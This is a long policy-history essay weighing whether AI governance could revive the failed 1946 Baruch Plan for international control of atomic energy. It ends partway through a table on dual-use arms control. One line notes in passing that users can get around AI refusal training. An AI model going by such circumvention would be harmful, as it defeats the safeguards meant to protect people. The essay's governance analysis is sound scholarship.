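# Whether advanced AI offers a second chance at global governance after the nuclear era

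## What the second-chance claim says

The second-chance claim is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) gives states another opportunity to create a strong international authority, after they failed to create one for atomic energy in the 1940s. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States proposed to the new United Nations that a single international body take charge of everything dangerous in nuclear technology, from uranium supplies to finished bombs. People at the time called this international control. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the proposal, which historians call the Baruch Plan. It was never adopted, and an arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union followed.

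Some writers and campaigners now see the same problem in AI. AI is dual-use, meaning that much the same knowledge and equipment can serve peaceful and harmful purposes, and its worst failures would cross borders. They argue that governments are in the same position as in 1946, but can now learn from the earlier failure.

The claim's chief advocate is Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur who works between Rome and Zurich. In *Harnessing AI Risk* (2023), he wrote that the world has "a second chance to tame and steer powerful technologies". A year later, in *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, he called the failure of 1946 humanity's "greatest missed opportunity" to build a peaceful international order. In July 2024 he convened the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which by early 2026 had ten member organizations and about forty advisers. Members include PauseAI,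 which campaigns for a halt to training the most powerful models, and a working group of the World Federalist Movement, which dates from 1947. In late 2026 the coalition reported spending about $7,500 a month and employing one full-time director.

Guerreschi names several better-known people outside the coalition who have pointed to the Baruch Plan as a model for AI, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Their commitment to the idea varies considerably. Bengio called the plan "an important avenue to explore", while Bostrom, in Guerreschi's wording, only "referenced the model".

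### Fissile material, weights and compute

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which in practice means plutonium or uranium rich in the rare isotope uranium-235. When a neutron splits a nucleus of this material, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. A reactor runs this chain reaction at a steady rate, while a bomb runs it all at once.

Reactors and bombs share most of their supply chain. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), and raising that share, or enrichment, is slow and expensive because the isotopes are chemically almost identical. Ordinary power reactors use uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is typically 90 percent or more, though skilled builders with enough material can make a weapon from anything above 20 percent.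 The operators of a plant that makes reactor fuel can reconfigure it to make bomb material. Plutonium forms in reactors when neutrons strike uranium, and chemists can separate it from the spent fuel. A committee of American officials and scientists recognized the problem as early as March 1946, writing in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the study on which Baruch drew, that peaceful and military atomic work were for much of their course "interchangeable and interdependent".

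Three institutions of the nuclear order come up throughout the debate. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto any Council decision that is not procedural under Article 27 of the UN Charter, according to the United Nations' *Voting System* page. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, keeps accounts of nuclear material and inspects civil sites to check that states do not divert it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, the five recognized nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament, and all may use nuclear energy peacefully.

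AI has no equivalent of uranium ore. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Developers start with more or less random weights, have the model predict the next fragment of a text, measure the error, and adjust the weights to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of fragments, then train the model further on tasks and on judgments of its answers, without writing any of the resulting abilities in by hand.

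All of that arithmetic runs on specialized chips in data centers, and people in the field call this computing power "compute". The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Compute accounts for a large part of a model's abilities, but better algorithms and data also improve them.

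Most of the difficulty in building an AI model lies in training it. The resulting weights are computer files, and anyone who downloads or steals them can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating that work. The owner still has the original files after a theft, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the owner's stock, which an inspector can notice by weighing it.

### Five premises

Guerreschi does not set his case out as a formal argument. Taken together, though, his essays and the coalition's appeals depend on five premises.

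1. States had a real first chance in 1946. Guerreschi reads the Baruch Plan as very nearly a democratic world government, and he blames its failure on the need for all five veto powers to consent. People with no stake in AI have also taken the plan seriously. The preface to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a congressional study from the 1970s, describes "an early, serious attempt", and Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, judged that Baruch's prophecy of a world living in fear had proved "all too accurate". A serious attempt need not have been a winnable one. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, searched the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI and concluded that failure was "overdetermined": the plan faced more obstacles than it would have taken to sink it.

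2. AI resembles the atom in the ways that matter for control. Guerreschi calls the two "extremely similar" in the nature and scale of their risks and in their economic benefits. In *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (2024) he cast the United States and China in the roles that the United States and the Soviet Union once played. Zaidi and Dafoe are more guarded: they give five likenesses between the early nuclear years and a future technology such as AI, then eleven differences.

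3. Governments can still limit the spread of dangerous AI. Here Guerreschi makes a large concession, since he reports a wide expectation that this will be "much more difficult to prevent" than the spread of nuclear weapons. His answer in 2023 was heavy enforcement, with intelligence agencies watching leading researchers and all sizable data centers.

4. Rivals could gain from a deal and could check that the other side kept it. Each government may hesitate to restrain its own AI developers for fear of helping the other. The proposal in *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* starts from that fear: if both bind themselves together, neither loses ground. The coalition has had less to say about checking. Its summary of its 356-page strategy memo points to pages 124 to 136 for enforcement, and much of the rest profiles people who might influence President Trump. Guerreschi,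 in *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, himself put lack of buy-in from the superpowers first among the ways the project could fail.

5. A window is open or will open, meaning a limited period in which states can make an agreement that is normally out of political reach. Zaidi and Dafoe identify two conditions that helped in the 1940s, a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of rupture in world politics. Guerreschi argued in early 2026 that the window for a US-China treaty was "narrow but real", citing four planned meetings between Trump and President Xi Jinping, polls in favor of a treaty, and unease about AI among Trump's advisers. He expected the first meeting in April. It took place from May 13 to 15, when Trump visited China, and AI was among the subjects, as Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) records. Others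 outside the coalition saw an opening too: Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged the two leaders to secure a strong agreement when Xi came to Washington in September.

The sections that follow test these premises.

These premises are not equally important to the argument. The history makes this a second chance, but even if the Baruch Plan never had any prospect of success, governments might still be right to try to control AI now. They would just lack the encouragement of a near miss. The premises about spread and about rivals are much harder to do without. An authority that cannot limit who has dangerous AI has nothing to control, and one that the United States and China stay out of would bind mainly the countries that matter least.

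Zaidi and Dafoe also caution against drawing strong conclusions from 1946 in either direction, because it is a single case and one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend focusing more on how officials formed their beliefs and plans than on the outcome itself.

Guerreschi has also changed his mind about who has to act. In January 2025, he argued in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) that the world could not rely on Washington and Beijing to define the treaty, and he wanted an assembly of many states to draft it. A year later he wrote that everything was in the hands of two men, Trump and Xi. The newer position may be more realistic, but it makes the second-chance claim depend heavily on what those two governments want.

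### Strong and weak versions

People can mean very different things by "international control" of AI. In the strong version, a world authority holds a monopoly on dangerous AI. Guerreschi proposed a version of this in 2023, in which member states would hand their most advanced AI to one global laboratory and a second body would enforce a ban on dangerous AI everywhere else, if necessary by embargo or even military strikes. He thought an "IAEA for AI" was a good start but "far from enough", partly because the IAEA did not stop North Korea, India or Pakistan from building bombs. In early 2025 he still argued that "nothing short of" a bold global federal organization would be enough.

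Weaker versions leave AI in national and private hands but add a common check, such as an inspectorate modeled on the IAEA or shared safety standards. The trade-talks proposal is a conditional treaty that would restrict AI development only when a serious threat, such as loss of human control, came close. Writers in Lawfare want the United States and China to set up and run the world's best AI laboratory together, because they think disarmament is much harder to apply to AI than to nuclear missiles. Their plan includes the strong version's shared laboratory but not its worldwide ban. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the lesson from the Baruch Plan that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted measures.

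The 1946 debate had the same division. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee began by studying inspection and decided unanimously that it offered "no prospect of security" on its own. The members reasoned that as long as nations ran the dangerous plants themselves, each would suspect the others, and no police force could keep up. They cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. They proposed removing the dangerous activities from national control altogether. States refused, and eleven years later they founded the IAEA, which is closer to the arrangement the committee had rejected.

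The nuclear record bears differently on each version of the claim. Whatever the IAEA has achieved supports an inspectorate for AI but does not directly support a monopoly. The collapse of the Baruch Plan counts against a monopoly, but it is only weak evidence against inspection, which many states later accepted. The coalition's own language has become harder to classify. In its late-2026 appeal for funds, the coalition calls for a "bold, binding treaty" under American and Chinese leadership, and it is not obvious whether that treaty would still create the world authority described in the earlier proposals.

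### Who disagrees

Some opponents deny the danger. In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, Guerreschi quotes the chief scientist at the chipmaker NVIDIA, who dismissed uncontrollable AI as science fiction. Critics of the nuclear analogy may accept the danger but argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy like electricity, and that no authority could lock it away like plutonium. Advocates of strategic competition ask first how an agreement would affect their own country's lead. ITIF's *Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question* (2026) proposes judging any bargain with Beijing by whether it strengthens America's long-term position in the industries that decide global power. Others doubt that states will ever hand over so much authority. Even a campaign that favors international rules can share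 this worry, and ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* interprets the Baruch Plan's failure as a sign of that reluctance. Another camp fears the proposed authority more than the technology. Guerreschi calls this fear understandable and acknowledges that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, than sign a treaty that might lead to a worldwide dictatorship.

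## How international control of atomic energy was attempted and failed, 1944 to 1949

The first proposals for controlling atomic weapons were given as private advice to Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, a year before the first test. Both men rejected the advice, but within two years the United States had adopted a far bolder plan as official policy.

### Secret advice, 1944 and 1945

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, feared that the bomb would set off an arms race after the war. He raised this fear with Churchill in May 1944 and with Roosevelt in August, and between the meetings he wrote a memorandum dated July 3. He wanted the Americans and the British to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on control while the three countries were still allies. He later wrote, in a text on the Nuclear Museum's website, that the need to forestall this shared danger offered "quite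 unique opportunities to bridge international divergences". Telling the Soviets would also reveal little, since Bohr knew that they had learned of the project by 1942, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

In the memorandum, as Zaidi and Dafoe summarize it, Bohr asked for a complete exchange of information, some guarantee of common security, and cooperation among scientists, but did not explain how anyone would check compliance or dispose of weapons. He did insist on openness, and an essay in The New York Review of Books recalls his view that effective control was impossible without "a very open world".

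Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression. But on September 19, 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill wrote in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) that the suggestion of an international agreement "is not accepted" and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Tube alloys was the British code name for the project. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

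On the same day, two American science administrators made a related argument to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. Vannevar Bush ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and James Conant chaired the National Defense Research Committee. In a memorandum of September 30, they told Stimson to count on a lead of three or four years at most. They argued that secrecy would therefore gain little time and might provoke the race it was meant to prevent. They wanted to share the science with all countries and keep only manufacturing and military details secret. Unlike Bohr, they also proposed a way to check compliance. An international organization would have unimpeded access to atomic laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities throughout the world, according to a history by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. In October the two men turned to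 the control of biological weapons, partly to try out the rules they hoped to recommend for the bomb, according to *Biological Warfare* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy.

The case for staying ahead was also strong inside the government. On April 23, 1945, Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves 1945) that the country's future would be "much safer" if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. His opinion would count for a great deal. Two days later, Stimson told the new president, Harry Truman, in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson 1945) that the United States almost certainly could not hold its sole position indefinitely.

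For months, Stimson hoped to trade atomic information for a freer political system inside the Soviet Union. By September 11, when he sent Truman *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he had given up on that bargain and favored a covenant instead. The Soviets would refrain from building bombs, while the Americans and British would share peaceful applications and promise not to use their own bombs. He had not worked out safeguards or penalties, and some who discussed the proposal in the cabinet thought he wanted to hand Stalin the bomb.

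### A plan in stages

Vannevar Bush made the first proposal with a timetable in November 1945. The secretary of state, James Byrnes, had expected the bomb to give him more leverage with the Soviets, and he came to support cooperation only when he found that it did not. On November 3, a week before talks with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Byrnes asked Bush for a policy paper.

Bush divided the process into three stages, according to OSTI. First, all nations would open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange practical information, such as industrial uses, and set up an inspection system. Finally, they would all agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, and the United States would convert its bombs. Each side would therefore have some evidence of the other's conduct before taking serious risks.

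The obvious difficulty was what would happen to American bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves tentatively assumed that the United States would keep making the explosive material, which could later fuel power plants. A Soviet reader would have seen the American stockpile growing while inspectors toured Soviet factories.

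In December, Byrnes took a looser version to Moscow that allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. He left key passages on the stages out of the text, which annoyed Truman, and he had not consulted skeptical members of Congress, who then worked against him. Still, Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), and the General Assembly created it in January 1946. The United States then needed a plan to present to the commission.

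### The Atomic Development Authority

Byrnes gave the job to a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, and the committee handed it to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only atomic physicist and had to teach the others the subject. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, contained the most detailed scheme of the period.

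The consultants started from inspection, as nearly everyone did, but gave it up as the main safeguard. The number of inspectors needed was only part of the problem. Inspectors could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and an agency that only policed would soon know less than the engineers it was policing. It would also struggle to hire good people, and the consultants compared its likely recruits to the men who had joined the Prohibition squads. Worst of all, if countries could lawfully run reactors for power but not for bombs, inspectors would have to judge their intentions, and mutual suspicion would give countries a reason to cheat.

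The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only an international body may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a uranium mine has broken the rules, and nobody has to prove what the ore is for. They called such a mine a "red light". The plan still included inspection, but inspectors would have a much easier task.

This was possible because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield an explosive, but only if one starts with a fair amount of uranium. Rich deposits of either metal occur in relatively few places. The consultants acknowledged that control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

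The body they proposed, the Atomic Development Authority, would take over the supply chain from the bottom up:

1. It would survey the world's uranium and thorium, own or lease every useful deposit, and run the mines and refineries.
2. It would build and operate the plants that enrich uranium and the reactors that make plutonium, including the existing American ones, and it would own everything they produced.
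3. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that no government could surprise it with a new method.
4. It would license the safer work to countries and companies, including medical tracers, small research reactors and some power stations, and lease them the fuel.

The last item left a good deal in national hands, but fuel for the licensed power stations had to come from the Authority's own reactors, which would generate about as much power as the stations they supplied. Barnard and colleagues therefore expected about half of all atomic power to remain an international monopoly.

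A government could still send soldiers into a plant on its soil, and the Authority would have only a token guard there. The consultants therefore proposed to spread mines, plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized the facilities on its territory, the others would have similar ones within their own borders and need not fall behind. In 1946 all the plants were in the United States, and other countries could rely only on American good intentions. But the proposal would also have put bomb-capable plants in countries that had none. If the Authority had collapsed, several powers would have begun an arms race at once, from nearly the same position.

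Denaturing was the plan's weakest technical idea. The consultants believed that the Authority could mix uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element, leaving it usable in a reactor but not readily usable in a bomb. Ordinary chemistry could not separate the isotopes. The consultants were more cautious about the idea than their readers were. They wrote that a determined country could remove the denaturant, and that making a few weapons from the fuel of one diverted power reactor might take two or three years.

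Newspapers took denaturing for something close to a technical cure, and Groves gathered a group of project scientists to correct the impression. In their statement of April 9, 1946, which Atomic Archive reproduces, they estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough material would take one to three years. They wrote that it would be unwise to count on even one year without reasonable assurance that no such plant already existed. Oppenheimer was among the twelve who signed. Zaidi and Dafoe call the reliance on denaturing misguided and think people could plausibly have seen this at the time. Relying on it was least misguided for uranium, but a country with its own enrichment plant could still reverse the denaturing.

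The plan required the United States to stop making bombs at some stage but did not say when. The consultants and Acheson's committee both left the date to negotiation and high policy. They acknowledged that the American monopoly would end either way, and they reassured Washington that if the scheme broke down halfway, the stockpiles and plants would still be in the United States.

### How so radical a plan became policy

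No other weapon of the 1940s attracted proposals like this plan, which would have placed far heavier obligations on states than the UN Charter did. Zaidi and Dafoe identify four conditions that allowed the plan to gain support.

In late 1945 many people expected any future major war to be atomic and feared it would destroy whole cities and kill millions. The recent war had also discredited ordinary diplomacy and made people more willing to consider extreme remedies. Governments were already rebuilding the international order, largely under American influence, and had just founded the United Nations and the Bretton Woods system for managing the world economy. Scientists had organized too, and about thirty of them went to Washington between October and December 1945 to lobby and give interviews, at a time when the public regarded atomic physicists as heroes.

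These conditions got the plan adopted, but they did not make its supporters very committed to it. Byrnes had set up the committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department. Officials who doubted that any agreement would work could still back negotiations, because these pleased the public and might end with Moscow taking the blame. The public was also conflicted. In September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long. Americans were also much more supportive of a promise not to use the bomb than of the machinery needed to enforce one. In October, 67 percent wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 percent supported international control through the Security Council.

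The opportunity for international control was already fading when the consultants finished their work in March 1946. In February the press had revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada and the United States, and George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, had sent his "Long Telegram" arguing that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech in March. In June The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, warned that keeping the subject before the public would be a task in itself, ten months after the first shock of the bomb.

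### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not intend to be, in his words, a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He brought in friends as advisers, though few of them knew much about atomic energy, and rewrote the plan.

In his speech to the UNAEC on June 14, 1946, Baruch kept the Authority and most of its functions. He added "immediate, swift, and sure" punishment for offenses such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or interfering with its work. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that a Council blocked by a veto could not use that time to respond.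 He left more of the mining and refining to private industry than the consultants had. The United States would stop making bombs only after the whole system, including the punishments, was in operation.

Zaidi and Dafoe also treat the demand for an early survey of raw materials as central to Baruch's plan. The survey would have opened Soviet territory to foreign geologists before the United States gave up anything comparable. They describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could look at the results and then walk away. This order of steps, the one that most favored the United States, was already part of the more generous plan, whose consultants had written that control of raw materials was the first job the Authority must undertake.

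Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the best-known criticism of that order. In a July letter to Truman, he wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around half the globe. Yet under the plan, he objected, Moscow would have to disclose this information immediately, and Washington would then decide whether to continue.

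Wallace overestimated the strength of the American position, as did almost everyone. A January 1946 military plan called for 196 atomic bombs to attack seventeen Soviet cities, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven bombs. Even Truman did not know the number was so low, and he was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947. An honest exchange of information would have weakened Washington's position too, by revealing how few bombs it had.

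Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, although Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Wallace all told him at the time that it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, they argued, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, up to war, with or without a Council vote. But Baruch had told the American public that the point was vital, which left him little room to give way. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, in its first detailed attack on the plan, concentrated instead on the stages, asking why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the process.

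Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented his government's counterproposal on June 19, reversing the American sequence. A treaty would ban atomic weapons, and their owners would destroy them within three months of it taking effect. Violations would be a "crime against humanity", but each country would set the penalties in its own law. Two UN committees under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply, would organize the exchange of information and see that states kept the agreement. In practice the United States would have disarmed first and relied on Soviet goodwill for the rest. Washington could not accept that, and historians think Moscow did not expect it to. Soviet records in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily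 believing that an agreement was "possible or desirable".

### The vote and the end of the monopoly

The UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) voted on the plan in December 1946. Ten countries voted in favor, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council in one passage, but they also call the votes UNAEC votes, and the total of twelve fits only the Commission, which consisted of the eleven countries then on the Council plus Canada. The abstentions amounted to a veto because the Commission could only make recommendations, the Soviet Union could block them in the Council, and any system of control that left out Soviet territory would have been meaningless. Talks continued, but by mid-1947 even Oppenheimer had lost hope and asked Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to have the United States withdraw.

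In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, surprising most American intelligence officers and military planners. The American monopoly had lasted four years and one month, counting from the first test in New Mexico.

Bush and Conant had come closest. Their estimate of three or four years was almost exactly right if counted from the first American bomb, and about a year too pessimistic if counted from September 1944, when they wrote. According to a 1945 paper in the Department of State's published records, the scientists, industrialists and officers closest to the project believed the Soviets could build a bomb unaided in four to twenty years. The consultants of 1946 expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. Groves's estimate varied, but from November 1945 he usually said twenty years. American planners assumed in one war plan that the monopoly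 would probably last until 1956.

Groves doubted that the Soviet Union could build a bomb quickly. He believed that it lacked high-grade uranium and could not exploit poor ore without a revolution in extraction techniques. He was also trying to buy up the world's supply, and claimed in December 1945 that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 percent of uranium output. He thought little of Soviet industry, comparing it to an oxcart beside an American automobile. But Soviet national income in 1946 was roughly fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project, by a calculation that Zaidi and Dafoe credit to Carl Shulman, so Stalin could pay for a bomb if he wanted one badly enough. The physicist Klaus Fuchs also passed the Soviets information from inside the project. Groves himself supported publishing an official account of how the Americans had built the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed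 30,000 copies in translation.

Few people could dispute Groves's estimate, because he kept the uranium purchases secret and the project's rules silenced scientists who disagreed. The estimate affected the negotiations. Groves convinced Truman that the monopoly would last, and Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a compromise partly because they thought that if the talks failed, the United States would remain dominant in atomic weapons for decades. If they had expected the monopoly to last only three more years, they might have been more open to a compromise.

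### Whether there was ever a real chance

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that better drafting or a better negotiator would probably not have prevented it. Some of the obstacles they describe were built into the problem. Any sequence of steps would have helped one side before the other, and the two sides disagreed about how much. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed where to bomb Soviet plants, a difficulty that affects arms control in general. Many American officials also thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe against a much larger Soviet army. Disputes over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran made each government trust the other less and less.

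Stalin decided Soviet atomic policy more or less alone. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb, he objected to foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race. His advisers distrusted the proposed Authority too. The physicist D.V. Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted in 1946 that any such body would probably be American in reality. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

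Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in remote alternative histories. The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior place in the world. The two powers might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, or been equal in both atomic and conventional arms, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. Leaders might have cared far more about the long-run danger of an arms race. Or the United States might have stopped the Soviet program by force or threats, as some generals and, by one account, the philosopher Bertrand Russell urged. This would hardly have been international control, and it was not a ready option, since the United States had thirteen bombs at the end of 1947, fifty in 1948, and little information about where to aim them.

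There is also a case that American choices explain more of the failure, and much of the evidence comes from historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite. They draw on Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* for the account of Baruch's vanity and how he hardened the plan. Shane Maddock's work supports the judgment that Baruch was at best weakly committed to control, and they also cite it for the harsher view that he designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Barton Bernstein found that American scientists spent far more effort in 1946 on securing civilian control of atomic energy at home than on examining their government's international proposal. Truman picked a negotiator to please Congress and had lost interest by mid-1946.

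All of this shows that Washington did not try very hard. Whether a harder try would have succeeded depends on Stalin, and the same scholarship gives little reason to think he would have agreed. David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb is among the sources for Stalin's commitment to building one after Hiroshima. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko describe American officials preparing to blame Moscow, but they also describe the Soviets using the talks for propaganda and to learn about the American program. By June 1946 the Soviets would probably have refused a fairer American offer too, though that refusal would have been more informative.

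The earlier period is harder to judge. Stalin fully committed to building a bomb only after Hiroshima, and nobody tried Bohr's recommendation to approach the Soviets while they were allies and the bomb did not yet exist. The Soviets already had their own program and spies in the American one, so an offer in 1944 might only have confirmed what Stalin suspected. Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected the idea together, so Roosevelt's death does not explain the lost opportunity. Craig and Radchenko think Truman was at first more inclined to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end.

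The evidence is weaker on the Soviet side. Zaidi and Dafoe concentrate on the United States because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions, and Gromyko's verdict is one diplomat's recollection after four decades. Calling the failure "overdetermined" is also a judgment about events that did not happen, drawn from a single case. It is compatible with their warning that one shock could have changed the outcome, provided the shock was large enough. For example, the historian Vladislav Zubok has suggested that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating toward the United States.

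## How far AI resembles nuclear technology

The atomic negotiations are a guide to AI only as far as the two technologies are alike. Guerreschi considers them very similar, but most scholars who compare them are more cautious. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works tend to justify the comparison on the same grounds: both technologies are dual-use, grew out of scientific breakthroughs, could transform society, could cause a catastrophe, and matter greatly to rival powers. Each similarity supports a different part of the second-chance claim, and some support it less than they seem to.

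### What each likeness contributes

Catastrophic risk gives governments a motive to accept global governance, since they rarely give up control of something valuable unless they fear the alternative more. In May 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk went further and called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, argues that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack is misleading, and likens today's threat to nuclear winter instead. If the harm builds up slowly, governments may never face a single moment when they have to act.

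Some people expect AI's power to transform society to push governments out of their routines, as the bomb did. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the scale of that earlier shock in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). In March 1945 the United States sent more than 300 bombers to burn Tokyo, and in August one aircraft destroyed Hiroshima with one bomb. But AI's power also gives governments more to lose from restraint. The bomb's effects were almost entirely military, while much of what people expect from AI is economic, so a government that held AI back would give up growth as well as weapons.

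Rivalry determines who has to sign an agreement but does not make them more likely to sign. Hatz found that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because the competitors want much more from AI than weapons. Stafford and colleagues, whose work she reviewed, model the competition as a mixture of an arms race and a race for patents. In their model, competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, and spending more on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

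Both technologies grew out of scientific research, which is a reason to act early. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, almost seven years before the first bomb test, and some of them foresaw the weapon. Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success, according to a study by Katja Grace that Hatz reviewed. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviewed, studied how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that even comparable secrecy would leave rival AI teams close behind the leader, with little time for any safety work the leader had put off. The likeness holds up well, since in both fields knowledge leaks and leads are short. This favors early talks but leaves less time to finish them.

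### Dual use, in two dimensions

The claim depends most on dual use. Governments can ban a technology that has no peaceful value, but when it has a great deal, they need some way to allow the good uses while preventing the bad ones. The 1946 plan tried to do this for atomic energy.

Civil and military nuclear work use the same materials and much of the same equipment, but they differ in ways that can be physically detected. Weapons-grade uranium is far more enriched than reactor fuel, and an inspector can measure the difference. As Panda points out, the IAEA can also use physics to define a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb. The type of facility is weaker evidence of purpose, because the same enrichment plant can make either product. In 1967 an American official observed that outsiders could often find a country's nuclear facilities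 but could rarely tell what went on inside them without an inspection.

AI weights have no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level. The same file might help design a vaccine or a pathogen, depending on the user and the request. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users can get around those refusals. Compute is the closest measurable equivalent, but Panda doubts that anyone can say how much of it makes a model dangerous, since data, training methods and system design matter too.

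Two political scientists have studied how differences of this kind affect arms control. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, start from the fact that almost all military technology has civilian relatives, and that states have nevertheless agreed to limit a lot of it. They therefore replace the yes-or-no label "dual-use" with two scales:

- *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version.
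- *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

States need more intrusive inspections to catch cheating when distinguishability is low, but those inspections are riskier when integration is high, because inspectors may also learn about other weapons and industries. A technology that is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating reveals too much.

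They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed position over time, which gave 29 cases.

| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | Record of arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, niche | 2 | Long-range missiles from 1970, early satellites | Agreements, with few obstacles from dual use |
| Easy to distinguish, widely integrated | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armored vehicles | Many agreements; states relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
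| Hard to distinguish, niche | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology, rockets before 1970 | Mixed; successful agreements were narrow or had intrusive inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, widely integrated | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites from 1970, motor vehicles | One notable agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, with major verification problems |

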